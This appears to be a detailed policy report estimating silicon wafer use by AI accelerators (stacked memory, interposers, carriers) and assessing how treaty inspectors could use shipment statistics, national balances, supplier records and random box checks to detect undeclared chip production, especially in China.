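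*2026年の半導体・SPE市場の見通し* (花屋, 2026) reports that SK hynix fills the gaps between stacked dies with moulding resin, while Samsung and Micron use an adhesive film. All three may later drop the tiny solder bumps between the dies and bond the metal contacts directly. That would affect the number of wafers only through the yield, since a 12-die stack needs 12 dies however they are joined.

Before stacking, the maker thins each memory wafer to a few tens of micrometres so that connections running through the silicon reach the back. A temporary carrier made of silicon or glass holds the wafer during this step. A laser can shine through a glass carrier to release the glue, as Meishi Journal explains in a guide to glass substrates. Glass carriers don't use silicon wafers. Silicon carriers do, but a maker can clean and reuse them. How often makers reuse them is much less clear than for reclaimed test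 wafers.

### The silicon behind one accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has two processor dies of about 850 mm² each and eight memory stacks, each with 12 memory dies and a base die. Memory makers rarely publish die sizes, so the table uses an assumed 110 mm² for every die in a stack, which could easily be off by 10%. An interposer that holds all of this has to cover at least 2,580 mm², or about 2,800 mm² with gaps between the parts.

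| Part | Pieces per accelerator | Silicon area | Wafers per million accelerators, if every piece works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2 dies | 1,700 mm² | 33,000 |
| Memory | 96 memory dies, 8 base dies | 11,400 mm² | 180,000 |
| Interposer | 1 slab | 2,800 mm² | 63,000 |
| Total | | 15,900 mm² | 276,000 |

Memory accounts for 72% of the area and the processor for 11%. The whole accelerator takes more than a quarter of a wafer, including the waste around the edges. Real production would need more wafers than the table shows because some pieces fail. The table also leaves out temporary carriers. A million accelerators would take another 180,000 wafers if each memory wafer needed a new silicon carrier, or 18,000 if each carrier could be used ten times.

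The interposer figure is an upper estimate. The H100 sits on a solid slab of silicon, but for Blackwell, TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded layer, which uses far less silicon. Without any interposer, the total would be 213,000 wafers.

SemiWiki roughly estimates that a processor with stacked memory on an interposer uses 2.5 to 3 times as much silicon as a traditional design, and that stacked memory takes twice the area per bit. If the memory dies in the table took half the area and there were no base dies or interposer, the accelerator would need about 7,000 mm² of silicon. The full 15,900 mm² is 2.3 times that, slightly below SemiWiki's range.

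### How much wafer demand this adds

Wafer makers agree that these uses matter but rarely say how much. SEMI (2026) reports that bonding and advanced packaging continued to support demand for 300mm polished wafers in the third quarter of 2026, but gives no number. According to Wang, GlobalWafers chair Doris Hsu said in 2024 that some packaging may need twice as many wafers as before. Her company sells those wafers, and "some packaging" could be a small part of the market.

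TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast* (2026) predicted in January that world demand for silicon would grow by nearly 7% this year, mostly because of AI processors and high-bandwidth memory. That figure includes the processors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of bonding and packaging. It also looks too low now, given how fast shipments grew in the third quarter.

Packaging capacity gives a rough estimate of how many wafers these packages use. Wang expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach almost 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and nearly double in 2025. If 80,000 interposer wafers a month were all solid silicon, they would be about 0.9% of the world's 300mm capacity. At 16 packages per wafer, they would be enough for 1.3 million accelerators a month like the one in the table. The memory for those accelerators would take 230,000 wafers a month. Ordinary memory of the same capacity would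 take roughly half as many, so stacking adds about 115,000 wafers a month.

Interposers and stacking would then add about 2% to world demand for 300mm wafers. If manufacturers used a new silicon carrier for every interposer wafer and every memory wafer, the figure would be closer to 6%. Both figures are based on TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025, which has probably grown since, and they exclude bonded NAND and power wiring on the back of the chip.

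### Why the ceiling gets looser but stays true

A state with a million blank wafers could make enough processor dies of Blackwell's size for 30 million accelerators if it made nothing else. If it also had to make the memory and the interposers, it would have enough wafers for only 3.6 million. The ceiling of 30 million is more than eight times what that state could make, but it is still a valid upper limit, because bonding and packaging never increase the number of processor dies that fit on a wafer.

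Using 3.6 million instead would be safe only if the state had no other source of memory and interposers. A count of blank wafers would not include memory stacks bought from abroad or stored before the agreement began, just as it would not include the dies Huawei got from TSMC.

Deducting the extra wafers from the total carries the same risk as deducting test wafers. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and puts the power wiring on the back needs 600,000 carrier wafers a year. Inspectors could confirm from the finished chips that the carriers exist, but probably not that they were new. A carrier has no transistors, so the fab might be able to use reclaimed wafers. If it did, and inspectors had deducted 600,000 new wafers, the fab would have enough spare wafers for 23 million H100-size dies at 60% yield.

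Temporary carriers are a bigger problem because they leave no trace in the product. A packaging plant could claim to use each silicon carrier once but use it ten times, or switch to glass. The wafers it saved would be high quality, since high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging require better flatness and purity than before, according to Wang. A logic fab could probably use polished wafers of that quality.

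Packages with several dies can also make a ceiling based only on leading-edge wafers too low. Teng and colleagues cite AMD's EPYC server processors, whose main circuits are made on a 7-nanometre process and whose input and output circuits are made on a cheaper 14-nanometre one. If a state moved a quarter of an accelerator's processor area to an older line, the same number of leading-edge wafers would make a third more accelerators. Inspectors who count only leading-edge wafers would have to allow for the smallest leading-edge die that would work in an accelerator.

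### Memory or interposers as a second check

Memory looks like a promising second check because it takes so much silicon. A million accelerators like Blackwell Ultra need at least 180,000 wafers for their memory, more than five times as many as for their processors. That is about a third of what an average-sized Chinese fab uses in a year, so it would be hard to miss in a memory fab's production records.

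Inspectors counting blank wafers could easily miss it, however. All those wafers would be only 0.5% of what China's 300mm fabs can use in a year, and a memory maker buys the same kind of polished wafer for ordinary memory. Inspectors would have to go into the fab and count wafers at the machines that etch connections through the silicon and thin it.

The number of accelerators per memory wafer also varies with the design. An H100 has five working stacks, each with eight memory dies and a base die, for a total of 45 dies. Blackwell Ultra has 104. If the dies are about the same size, the memory wafers for a million Blackwell Ultras would be enough for 2.3 million H100s. Some designs don't use stacked memory. Qualcomm's AI200, for instance, uses the type of memory found in phones. A limit based on stacked memory would not cover such chips, though they may be less suited to training large models.

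Interposers are closer to the finished accelerator, and each package needs only one, so converting wafers to accelerators is simpler. But interposers are made from ordinary polished wafers, and the older fabs that can print them are much more common than leading-edge fabs. A designer can also replace the solid interposer with small bridges, as Nvidia did, or eventually with glass. Inspectors would do better to count the packages leaving the packaging plant than the wafers going in.

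Both checks also have to allow for stocks between factories. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* reports that bottlenecks in CoWoS packaging have caused semi-finished wafers to pile up. If a state's records show enough memory for two million accelerators but only one million finished ones, the remaining memory may be waiting to be packaged. As with Eswin's unsold wafers, inspectors could count this stock again the following year. If it had gone without a matching rise in declared accelerators, an undeclared packaging line would be a likely explanation.

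## Comparing wafer shipments with wafer starts

Before entering any factory, inspectors can compare the number of wafers that makers ship with the number that fabs start. The published totals differ by millions of wafers a year, mostly because of how the industry collects its statistics. If they agreed closely, wafers bought for a large secret fab would show up as an excess of shipments over starts.

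### What SEMI counts

The standard shipment figures come from SEMI's Silicon Manufacturers Group, a committee of wafer makers. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics* covers polished wafers (including new test wafers), epitaxial wafers and non-polished wafers, from one to 12 inches in diameter. It excludes solar wafers and counts only what makers ship to end users, so it should not count twice a polished wafer that one maker sells to another to add an epitaxial layer.

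SEMI lists seven members of the group: the five established makers, Taiwan's Wafer Works, and Okmetic, NSIG's Finnish subsidiary. No mainland Chinese maker of 300mm wafers is on the list. SEMI doesn't say that it excludes these makers' output, but the list fits Silverado's account that the figures come mostly from non-Chinese producers.

Members report their actual shipments. An older SEMI page describes companies sending their numbers to an outside financial firm, which checked them and passed only the totals to SEMI. This protects trade secrets, but SEMI may therefore be unable to tell inspectors what any one company sold.

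The figures don't show how many wafers went to China either. SEMI sorts wafer shipments by destination into North America, Japan, Europe, Taiwan and "Other Pacific". It lists China separately in its data on chip-making equipment and gases, but for wafers "Other Pacific" presumably includes China along with South Korea and Singapore. SEMI gives this regional breakdown to the participating companies and publishes a world total. A treaty body would need the companies' original submissions.

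### From area to 300mm wafers

SEMI reported shipments of 12,973 million square inches for 2025 and 3,756 million for the third quarter of 2026. A 300mm wafer has an area of 109.56 square inches, so these totals equal the area of 118.4 million and 34.3 million 300mm wafers. The actual numbers of 300mm wafers are lower because the totals include smaller wafers.

When SEMI's public releases break down shipments by diameter, they mainly give growth rates. For example, SEMI (2025) reported that 300mm shipments grew 6% in the first quarter of 2025 while shipments of smaller sizes declined. The 300mm share of shipments has to be taken from companies and brokers who quote SEMI's fuller data. Huajin Securities' *西安奕材（688783.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2025), a Chinese broker's report on Eswin, cites SEMI as saying that 300mm wafers made up more than 75% of the area shipped in 2024. NSIG (沪硅产业) reports that shipments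 of wafers of 200mm and below fell by about 3.5% in 2025.

Smaller wafers therefore made up at most 25% of the area in 2024. Their area shrank in 2025 while the total grew by 5.8%, so they made up at most 23% that year, and 300mm wafers made up at least 77%. Schilling's estimate of world capacity implied a 300mm share of 79% for the third quarter of 2026. A range of 77 to 80% gives 91 to 95 million 300mm wafers for 2025. An inspector who treated the whole total as 300mm wafers would overcount by at least 23 million.

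### Two totals for the same year

NSIG quotes SEMI's total for wafer shipments in 2025 as 12,898 million square inches, 75 million less than SEMI's own press release. The difference equals about 685,000 wafers of 300mm, enough for 26 million H100-size dies at 60% yield.

The likely explanation is that SEMI keeps two series. Its quarterly statistics include non-polished wafers, while its annual forecasts exclude them. In October 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that shipments would grow by 5.4% to 12,824 million square inches, which puts 2024 shipments at about 12,167 million. Growth from that figure to 12,898 million would be 6.0%, which matches NSIG's 6%. With non-polished wafers included, SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Start Recovery in Late 2024* (2025) puts 2024 shipments at 12,266 million, and growth would be only 5.2%.

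Another clue is that NSIG forecasts 13,493 million square inches for 2026 and describes this as 5.2% growth. That rate is correct only if the 2025 total was 12,824 million, the figure in SEMI's narrower forecast.

A similar gap appears in other years. For 2020, the wider series gives 12,407 million square inches, while SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments Projected to Log Robust Growth Through 2024* (2021) gives 12,290 million without non-polished wafers, a difference of 117 million. The gap was about 100 million in 2024 and 75 million in 2025. Neither SEMI nor NSIG has confirmed that non-polished wafers explain the gap, and a later revision could account for part of it. But the 685,000 missing wafers were probably non-polished wafers for simple components, so an inspector who subtracted one official total from the other would probably be looking for 300mm wafers that never existed.

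### How analysts measure fab capacity

Nobody publishes worldwide wafer starts, so outsiders begin with fab capacity. The OECD's *The chip landscape* describes the main commercial databases. SEMI's World Fab Watch lists the location, capacity, technology and planned expansions of every fab in the world, and SEMI updates it every quarter. TechInsights' 300mm Watch does much the same for 300mm fabs only. The OECD found that neither database was complete or fully accurate, and corrected them with company accounts, expert interviews and press reports.

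The sources differ widely on which logic processes Samsung's contract chipmaking business has. Samsung's website listed eleven, TechInsights eight and SEMI five. SEMI included 9- and 11-nanometre processes that were not on Samsung's list, and omitted the 4-, 5- and 7-nanometre processes that were. Such errors may not affect estimates of a fab's total capacity, but they would badly distort a count limited to leading-edge lines.

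Capacity forecasts can also be wrong because companies delay or cancel fabs. The OECD lists Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and Samsung fabs in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, among those whose prospects changed between updates. SEMI's figure of 3.21 million wafers a month for China in 2026 is also a forecast, and some of the fabs included in it may have opened late.

Wafer starts are lower than capacity when orders are weak, machines break down or engineers are still adjusting a new line. They can also exceed the stated capacity, as at Hua Hong, because capacity depends on the mix of products. Chips with fewer layers take less machine time, so a fab that switches to them can start more wafers. Converting capacity into starts therefore requires each fab's utilization rate.

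### A world balance for 2025

NSIG quotes a SEMI forecast that world 300mm capacity will reach 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028, growing about 7% a year from 2024. Working backwards at that rate gives about 9.1 million a month in 2025, or 109 million for the year. The table compares the number of wafers fabs would have used with the number wafer makers sold.

| Millions of 300mm wafers, 2025 | Low | High | Basis |
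|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments in SEMI's total | 91 | 95 | 77–80% of the area |
| Sales by Chinese makers | 15 | 21 | Eswin 8, NSIG 6–7.5, others 1–5 |
| Total supply | 106 | 116 | |
| Product wafers started | 87 | 98 | 80–90% of capacity |
| New test wafers | 15 | 33 | 15–25% of all wafers bought |
| Interposers and carriers | 1 | 5 | few or many new carriers |
| Total use | 103 | 136 | |

The utilization range and the sales of the smaller Chinese makers are assumptions. At the midpoints, makers supplied 111 million wafers and fabs used 119.5 million, a shortfall of 8.5 million. At the extreme values, the results range from a surplus of 13 million to a shortfall of 30 million.

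Even the midpoint gap is far too large to be evidence of cheating. That many wafers would be enough for more than 300 million H100-size dies, about 15 times the number of frontier AI chips in the world. The gap also has the wrong sign, since a secret fab would make supply exceed declared use. Diverting 240,000 wafers, a year's supply for a fab starting 20,000 a month, would change the gap by less than 3%.

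The balance supports the view that SEMI's figures leave out most wafers from Chinese makers. If SEMI's total already included them, world supply would be at most 95 million wafers, 8 million short of even the lowest estimate of use. Fabs would then have had to run well below 80% of capacity or draw down their stocks.

Revenue figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. TechInsights puts 2025 wafer sales at $13.4 billion, and SEMI puts them at $11.4 billion. NSIG's figure for the world market is $12.7 billion, which matches SEMI's after subtracting $1.27 billion for silicon-on-insulator wafers. If TechInsights also includes silicon-on-insulator wafers, they explain all but about $0.7 billion of the gap between TechInsights and SEMI. Eswin and NSIG together earned roughly that much from 300mm wafers, so TechInsights may count some Chinese sales that SEMI does not.

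Estimating supply from the five established makers' market share gives a different answer. If Siltronic's figure of about 75% applied to 300mm wafers, and the five made nearly all the 300mm wafers in SEMI's total, world supply would be 121 to 127 million wafers, and the midpoint shortfall would become a surplus of about 4.5 million. But other makers would then have sold 30 to 32 million wafers, which is about Bernstein's estimate of China's full capacity. Huajin Securities puts the five companies' share of 300mm shipments at about 80% in 2024, and a difference of a few percentage points in that share is enough to turn a shortage of wafers into a surplus.

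### Wafers in storage

The midpoint shortfall equals about 26 days of use, so fabs could have covered it by running down their stocks. The evidence conflicts on whether they did.

NSIG says chipmakers hoarded wafers during the shortage of 2020 to 2022, then cut their safety stocks from over 90 days to 45–60 days. However, the passage is about two subsidiaries that mainly sell wafers of 200mm and below. NSIG was also explaining to the stock exchange why these subsidiaries had few firm orders, so it had a reason to present short orders and small stocks as normal for the whole industry.

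*Sumco Soars But Their Downturn Recovery Still Remains Very Much A Work In Progress* (Keating, 2026) gives nearly the opposite account. Keating writes that long-term contracts forced chipmakers to accept wafers they didn't need during the downturn, and that most stocks were still at record levels in May 2026. The main exception was 300mm wafers for high-end working memory, where stocks were falling quickly. Siltronic likewise reports that makers of power chips had high stocks at the end of 2025. Stocks probably differ by customer and type of chip, so no single number of days of stock would suit a whole country.

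Shipment statistics can't show how many wafers fabs started, because a wafer counts as shipped whether the buyer uses it or stores it. Between 2022 and 2023, world shipments fell by 2,111 million square inches, equal to 19 million 300mm wafers. Part of the fall came from lower chip production and part from fabs using up wafers they already had. In the first three quarters of 2026, shipments were 11% higher than a year earlier, while fab capacity was growing by about 7% a year. Fabs may have been using more of their capacity, rebuilding their stocks or both.

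The next table applies NSIG's figures to China's 300mm fabs at full capacity, not counting test wafers.

| Fall in stocks | Wafers released | H100-size dies at 60% yield | Supply for a fab starting 20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 106,000 | 4 million | 5 months |
| 60 to 45 days | 1.6 million | 60 million | nearly 7 years |
| 90 to 60 days | 3.2 million | 120 million | 13 years |
| 90 to 45 days | 4.7 million | 180 million | 20 years |

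Late deliveries cause similar but smaller errors. Siltronic moved some deliveries from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, and its sales rose from €300 million to €372 million. If sales in the two quarters would otherwise have been equal, it delayed about €36 million of sales, equivalent to about 430,000 wafers of 300mm diameter at SEMI's average price. An inspector whose count ended on 30 September would have had to look for those wafers at Siltronic instead of at its customers.

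### How long stored wafers stay usable

The silicon crystal does not spoil at room temperature, but its surface slowly changes. A very thin oxide grows on it in air, and vapours from the plastic box or traces of cleaning chemicals can leave haze and particles. A fab can wash off most of this before production, and a reclaimer can repolish a wafer that needs more.

Few firm figures exist for the shelf life of wafers. NSIG keeps some finished wafers for more than a year, so makers evidently expect to sell wafers of that age. NSIG wrote down its stock by 261 million yuan in 2025, but it attributes this to falling prices, not spoilage. This doesn't show that a leading-edge fab would accept a five-year-old wafer. But a state that can clean, inspect and if necessary repolish its wafers could probably use them after many years, so inspectors should not assume that old stock is unusable.

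A stockpile wouldn't need much space. Makers usually pack 300mm wafers 25 to a box, so 240,000 wafers would fill 9,600 boxes, or six or seven 40-foot shipping containers. China's fabs buy roughly 48 million new wafers a year at full capacity, including test wafers. If they bought 1% more than they needed in each of the five years before an agreement, they would have 2.4 million spare wafers, enough to supply the secret fab for ten years. At Eswin's average price, the spare wafers would cost about $110 million.

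### A balance for China in 2026

The same calculation for China gives a value for each term in the ceiling on wafer starts and subtracts exports from the rest. Some of the table's figures are full-year projections because 2026 is not over.

| Millions of 300mm wafers, 2026 | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 22 | 35 | Eswin 11–12.5, NSIG 8–10, others 3–12 |
| Imports | 12 | 20 | 300mm share of 60–100% of customs weight |
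| Exports | 1 | 8 | the high figure is a third of customs weight |
| Opening stock | 5 | 12 | 45–90 days at fabs, plus makers' stocks |
| Reclaimed wafers returned to production | 0 | 1 | allowance for an unmeasured source |
| Ceiling on wafer starts | 31 | 67 | |

Domestic production is the most uncertain term. The range for Eswin assumes that it kept making at least a million wafers a month after June, and the range for NSIG assumes that its production did not exceed its capacity at the end of 2025. Little is known about how much of their capacity the smaller makers use.

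The trade figures start from the weights Silverado reports for January to April, multiplied by three. Counting every imported wafer as 300mm gives about 20 million a year. The lower figure, 12 million, is based on the assumption that smaller wafers make up 40% of the weight, a larger share than in world shipments. Exports are harder to estimate. Their full weight would equal 23 million 300mm wafers a year, but much of it must be other products, and both export figures in the table are based on guesses about how much.

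The high ceiling of 67 million uses the low figure for exports, so that as little as possible is subtracted, while the low ceiling of 31 million uses the high figure. China's declared fabs probably start between 31 and 39 million product wafers a year, depending on how early new lines opened and how full they run. Inspectors can't safely use the low ceiling because China could exceed it without hiding any production.

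At the midpoints, production and trade supply about 40 million wafers, not counting opening stock. The fabs would use about 44 million, including new test wafers and a small allowance for carriers. The shortfall of 4 million could mean China's fabs ran their stocks down by about a month's supply, or that one of the guesses is wrong.

If inspectors confirmed 35 million starts from the fabs' own records, the high ceiling would leave 32 million wafers unaccounted for. That is enough to supply more than 130 secret fabs each starting 20,000 wafers a month, or over 1,200 times the number needed for a million H100-size dies. Public data therefore can't set a useful limit on how many chips China could be making in secret.

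### How much better records would help

With access to wafer plants, customs records, warehouses and fabs, inspectors could replace most of these guesses with counts, but the errors would still add up. The midpoints of the five terms in the ceiling plus the 35 million starts total about 93 million wafers. Even if inspectors measured each of these quantities to within 1%, the combined error could reach 930,000 wafers, nearly four times what the secret fab would use in a year.

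To keep the combined error below the secret fab's 240,000 wafers, every term would have to be accurate to about 0.26%. To keep it below the 26,000 wafers needed for a million H100-size dies, every term would have to be accurate to 0.03%. Random errors partly cancel out, which would roughly halve the combined error in the 1% case, but a cheating state would try to push every error in the same direction. New test wafers would add several million to the unexplained total unless inspectors had watched the fabs destroy them.

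Repeating the balance every year would help with stocks in particular. If inspectors count the wafers in storage at the start of each year, a fab can't keep claiming to have used up the same reserve. Errors in production and trade figures could still recur annually. The opening count matters most, because a reserve that inspectors miss then never appears in the later accounts. If they missed 30 days of China's stock, 3.2 million wafers would be left out of the count, enough to supply the secret fab for 13 years.

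## Supplier qualification and customer records as evidence

National totals are too rough to reveal a secret fab, but records of individual orders are more precise. A fab tests a new supplier's wafers for months before using them to make chips for sale, and both companies keep records of the tests and every later delivery. A secret fab that bought its wafers in the ordinary way would leave the same records.

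### How a fab approves a new wafer

Changing the wafer can change how the chips perform. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments Polysilicon Section 232 Investigation* (2025), manufacturers start to set a chip's final properties when they grow the crystal. If the crystal contains too much oxygen or the wrong doping, the fab can't easily correct the problem later. Nair and Chin (2019), in *General Process Change Qualification framework for Wafer Fabrication*, write that any change to a fab's process must be qualified under industry standards and the fab's own specifications. They add that outsiders often know little about how companies qualify changes. Fabs follow a similar general sequence, though the details differ.

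The fab sends the wafer maker a specification, and the wafer maker sends back a few boxes of samples. In *How to Find the Right Silicon Wafer Supplier*, the vendor Wafer World advises buyers to check samples for surface quality, flatness, bow (how far the wafer curves), cleanliness and packaging. At incoming inspection, an advanced fab also measures resistivity, oxygen and metals, and compares the results with the supplier's certificate.

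Engineers then put some wafers through short runs, which cover only part of the process. They might heat the wafers, grow a film and polish it flat, then look for warping, crystal damage or new particles. A short run takes days or weeks, so the fab can reject a bad wafer without waiting months for finished chips.

If the short runs go well, the fab makes real chips on the new wafers. Wafers move through a fab in lots of up to 25, and engineers often split a lot between wafers from the old and new suppliers. Both groups pass through the same machines at about the same time, so a consistent difference in yield probably comes from the wafers.

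One lot isn't enough to find a small difference in yield between two suppliers' wafers. If each half of the lot has 12 wafers with 63 H100-size dies, and 60% of the dies work, chance alone can produce a gap of about 5 percentage points. To detect a gap of one point, engineers need about 300 wafers from each supplier, and more if defects cluster on particular wafers, as they tend to. Each lot also spends one to four months in the fab.

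Reliability tests show whether the chips keep working. In a common industry plan, engineers run 77 chips from each of three lots at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If none of the 231 chips fails, they can be about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail the test.

The fab then buys small batches and watches its yield before it approves the wafer for volume production. NSIG (沪硅产业) says customer approval and introduction take one to two years for high-end 300mm wafers. It gives dated examples only for smaller wafers, from its subsidiary Xin'ao. Some customers began small-scale production on Xin'ao's arsenic-doped 200mm wafers in the second half of 2025, and Xin'ao expected full volume a year later. In July 2026, customers were still testing samples of some of Xin'ao's other wafers, and Xin'ao expected to sell the first small batches in the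 first half of 2027.

After approval, the wafer maker normally has to tell the fab in advance if it wants to change its crystal-growing recipe, its polishing slurry or the plant that makes the wafer. The fab may then repeat some of the tests.

### What suppliers know about their customers

A fab that switches suppliers has to repeat most of these tests for each process that will use the new wafer. Even a familiar supplier needs fresh approval for a new plant, as Siltronic did in Singapore. Fabs therefore tend to keep only a few suppliers for each process, which protects them against a problem at one supplier's plant without the expense of testing every wafer on the market.

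Each supplier builds up a file on the fab that contains every version of the specification, the delivery addresses, order forecasts, and complaints. When a fab complains about scratched wafers, it usually identifies the box and sends inspection results. The complaint is good evidence that the wafers reached that fab and that somebody there opened the box.

Fabs also give their wafer suppliers some yield data, but they guard their exact yields closely. A supplier may learn that its wafers gave 1% more working dies than a rival's without learning whether the fab's overall yield was 40% or 80%. Inspectors should therefore not expect to work out a fab's chip output from its supplier's files.

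A lack of correspondence can also be evidence. A fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would receive 9,600 boxes a year, at 25 wafers per box. A real customer of that size would normally send forecasts, ask technical questions and complain about some deliveries. If a company bought that many wafers and did none of this, inspectors would have reason to ask who was using them.

The fab's files also contain change notices from its wafer supplier, which would show when the supplier opened a new crystal-growing hall or moved polishing to another site. Inspectors could compare the notices sent to several customers with the plants the supplier had declared.

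### Ten-year contracts and monthly orders

To judge whether an order is normal, inspectors need to know what the customer agreed to buy. Some contracts settle this years in advance, while others leave it open until a few months before delivery.

In July 2026 the American memory maker Micron (2026) announced $500 million in financing for GlobalWafers' 300mm plant in Sherman, Texas. The companies also plan a ten-year supply agreement that would give Micron access to the plant's output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron commits $500 million to GlobalWafers' Texas wafer plant*. Chen (2026) reports in *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply* that the agreement would be GlobalWafers' longest ever and possibly its largest.

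Micron's announcement gave no price or number of wafers. At the average 2025 price of $113 a wafer, the $500 million would buy 4.4 million wafers, or about 37,000 a month for ten years. However, the money is meant to support the plant and may not be an advance payment for wafers.

The deal was also not final. Micron said it still depended on definitive agreements, approvals and closing conditions. GlobalWafers described it as a "mutual intent", according to Focus Taiwan (2026), and PCIM's *Strategic collaboration to strengthen U.S. semiconductor supply chain* reports that later agreements would settle the details. Inspectors would need the signed contract. If it fixed annual quantities, they could compare those with the number of wafers leaving Sherman and arriving at Micron's fabs.

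沪硅产业 describes a very different arrangement at Xin'ao and Okmetic, the subsidiaries that mainly make 200mm and smaller wafers. Their customers sign annual framework agreements that usually settle only who may supply, how to set the price and who gets priority. Customers then place short-term orders, which they update monthly or quarterly, and the subsidiaries schedule production one to six months ahead.

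NSIG presents this as normal practice for leading wafer makers in China and abroad. The Micron agreement is a counterexample, and so are the contracts that, by Keating's account, forced chipmakers to accept wafers they didn't need. Market conditions probably explain much of the difference. Okmetic used 81% of its polished-wafer capacity in 2025, and Xin'ao used 66% of its epitaxial-wafer capacity, so their customers could expect to get wafers whenever they needed them. A buyer of 300mm wafers during a shortage has more reason to commit to purchases in advance.

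Long contracts give inspectors a record of planned purchases, but a fab with too many wafers could say, perhaps truthfully, that its contract required it to take them. Monthly orders follow actual use more closely, but leave inspectors with little to compare them against. NSIG says its customers can't predict their wafer starts more than six months ahead, so longer forecasts would be a poor test of whether an order was suspicious.

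### Orders, addresses and specifications that need explaining

An order larger than a fab's declared production can explain is a warning sign, but honest customers' purchases change so much that a small increase would be hard to notice. 沪硅产业 reports Okmetic's sales to its ten largest customers in 2024 and 2025, identified by number. Seven customers are on both lists. Sales to the largest fell by 35%, sales to another rose by 52%, and the median change, up or down, was 26%. These figures are in euros, so changes in price and product explain some of the variation.

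Wafers for a million H100-size dies would add only about 5% to the purchases of an average-sized Chinese 300mm fab. Supplying a secret fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would add 44%. Even a 44% increase is smaller than the largest increase on Okmetic's lists. A state could also divide the extra orders among several declared fabs.

A new delivery address is easier to judge, because inspectors only have to check whether it is on the list of declared sites. China has only about 70 working 300mm fabs, so the list would be fairly short even with warehouses, packaging plants and reclaimers included. Many unlisted addresses would have innocent explanations, such as a toolmaker that needs wafers to test its machines, but inspectors could visit and count the wafers there.

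Wafer specifications could reveal a fab's plans for undeclared advanced chips, and inspectors could also use them to look for supposedly unrelated buyers ordering to the same specification. Orders for standard wafers would often match, but a match in several custom details, such as the edge shape and a narrow oxygen range, might mean that one buyer had copied the other's process.

### How a reporting duty could work

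An agreement could require companies to report these transactions routinely, so that inspectors wouldn't have to request each file. This would implement Baker's proposed checks on fabs' purchases and suppliers' sales. Everyone who handles 300mm wafers would have to report, since buyers could avoid the system by going through any company left out of it.

| Who reports | What they report | How often |
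|---|---|---|
| Wafer makers | boxes shipped, type of wafer, buyer and delivery address | monthly |
| Wafer makers | stocks, new customers, and qualifications begun or completed | quarterly |
| Traders, reclaimers and firms that add epitaxial layers | wafers received and passed on, with both addresses | monthly |
| Fabs and other users | wafers received, started, scrapped, returned and in stock | monthly |

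Monthly reports would give inspectors a chance to act before a diverted wafer became a finished accelerator. With quarterly reports, a wafer delivered in January might already be a finished chip when inspectors read about it in April.

Much of the information already exists. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Market Monitor* (2023), a paid report, analyzes quarterly shipments by wafer size and gives the inventories of the five largest suppliers. 沪硅产业 says that, for its reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, its auditor obtained detailed records of purchases and of stock received, issued and held. Inspectors would need similar records that count wafers and give a delivery address for each shipment.

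Auditors could compare a supplier's shipment records with its invoices, bank receipts and freight documents, and with the fab's record of what arrived. They should choose some of the shipments to check themselves, because a company that picks the examples can leave out those with false records. The treaty body should appoint and pay the auditors so that they don't depend on the companies they check.

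Random checks could find a diversion that is too small to show up in national totals. If a share f of all boxes is diverted and inspectors check n boxes at random, then:

chance of picking at least one diverted box = 1 − (1 − f)^n

China's fabs would buy about 48 million new wafers a year at full capacity, or 1.9 million boxes. The table shows how many boxes inspectors would have to check for a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted box.

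| Diversion in one year | Boxes diverted | Boxes to choose from | Boxes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million H100-size dies, anywhere in China | 1,040 | 1.9 million | 5,500 |
| A secret fab starting 20,000 wafers a month, supplied from anywhere in China | 9,600 | 1.9 million | 600 |
| One million H100-size dies, through one known fab of average size | 1,040 | 22,000 | 60 |

Even 5,500 boxes a year is only about 15 a day. A national balance would have to be accurate to 0.03% to reveal the same diversion, so checking boxes looks much more practical.

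The calculation works only if inspectors can recognise a diverted box when they pick it. They could choose boxes delivered in the past few weeks and ask the fab to show them the wafers, most of which should still be in storage or on the production line. A fab that had diverted the wafers might show other ones instead, unless the supplier had recorded each wafer's serial number. Inspectors also can't pick a box that both the supplier and the fab have left out of their records.

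### Protecting trade secrets

Companies would have good reasons to resist such detailed reporting. A competitor could learn how fast a fab was growing from a list of deliveries, and something about the fab's next process from a specification. In its published reply, 沪硅产业 replaces most customer names with numbers and gives its subsidiaries' capacity utilization but not their output.

Inspectors could accept some of the same protections. They wouldn't need prices or exact yields, and a broad wafer category such as "lightly boron-doped, epitaxial" would be enough for most reports. They would ask for the full specification only when an order needed explaining.

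Customer names are harder to remove, because inspectors have to add up what a fab buys from all its suppliers. Every supplier must therefore use the same code for the same fab. NSIG's lists wouldn't allow this, because NSIG numbers each subsidiary's customers separately. The treaty body could assign the codes and let only a few staff see which fab each one stood for. SEMI's old practice of collecting figures through an outside financial firm is only a partial model, because inspectors would need the separate entries as well as the totals.

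A supplier could also keep most of its ledger on its own premises and send the treaty body a digital fingerprint of the file each month. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. Inspectors who later asked to see particular shipments could use it to check that the supplier had not rewritten the ledger, but not whether the original entries were true.

### When the state directs the wafer maker

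A government that controls both the wafer maker and the buyer would find it easier to leave a delivery out of both companies' books than to invent a customer, which would take believable forecasts, complaints and payments. The two companies' records would still match after the omission, so inspectors would have to count wafers inside the plant.

Eswin's foreign customers, such as Micron and TSMC, could provide some independent evidence. Large chipmakers often inspect a supplier's plant before they approve its wafers, and they would expect to hear about changes to the lines that supply them. Their files might reveal a production line that Eswin had not declared, but would not show where Eswin's other wafers went. A government could keep a secret line out of these files by never using it to supply foreign customers.

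### Buying through a declared fab

A declared fab could order more wafers than it needs and pass the rest to a secret one. The supplier's records would be accurate and complete, but they would show only a regular customer ordering an approved wafer for its usual address, perhaps in slightly larger quantities. Making a million H100-size dies a year would take about 87 extra boxes of wafers a month, and the whole year's supply would fit in one shipping container.

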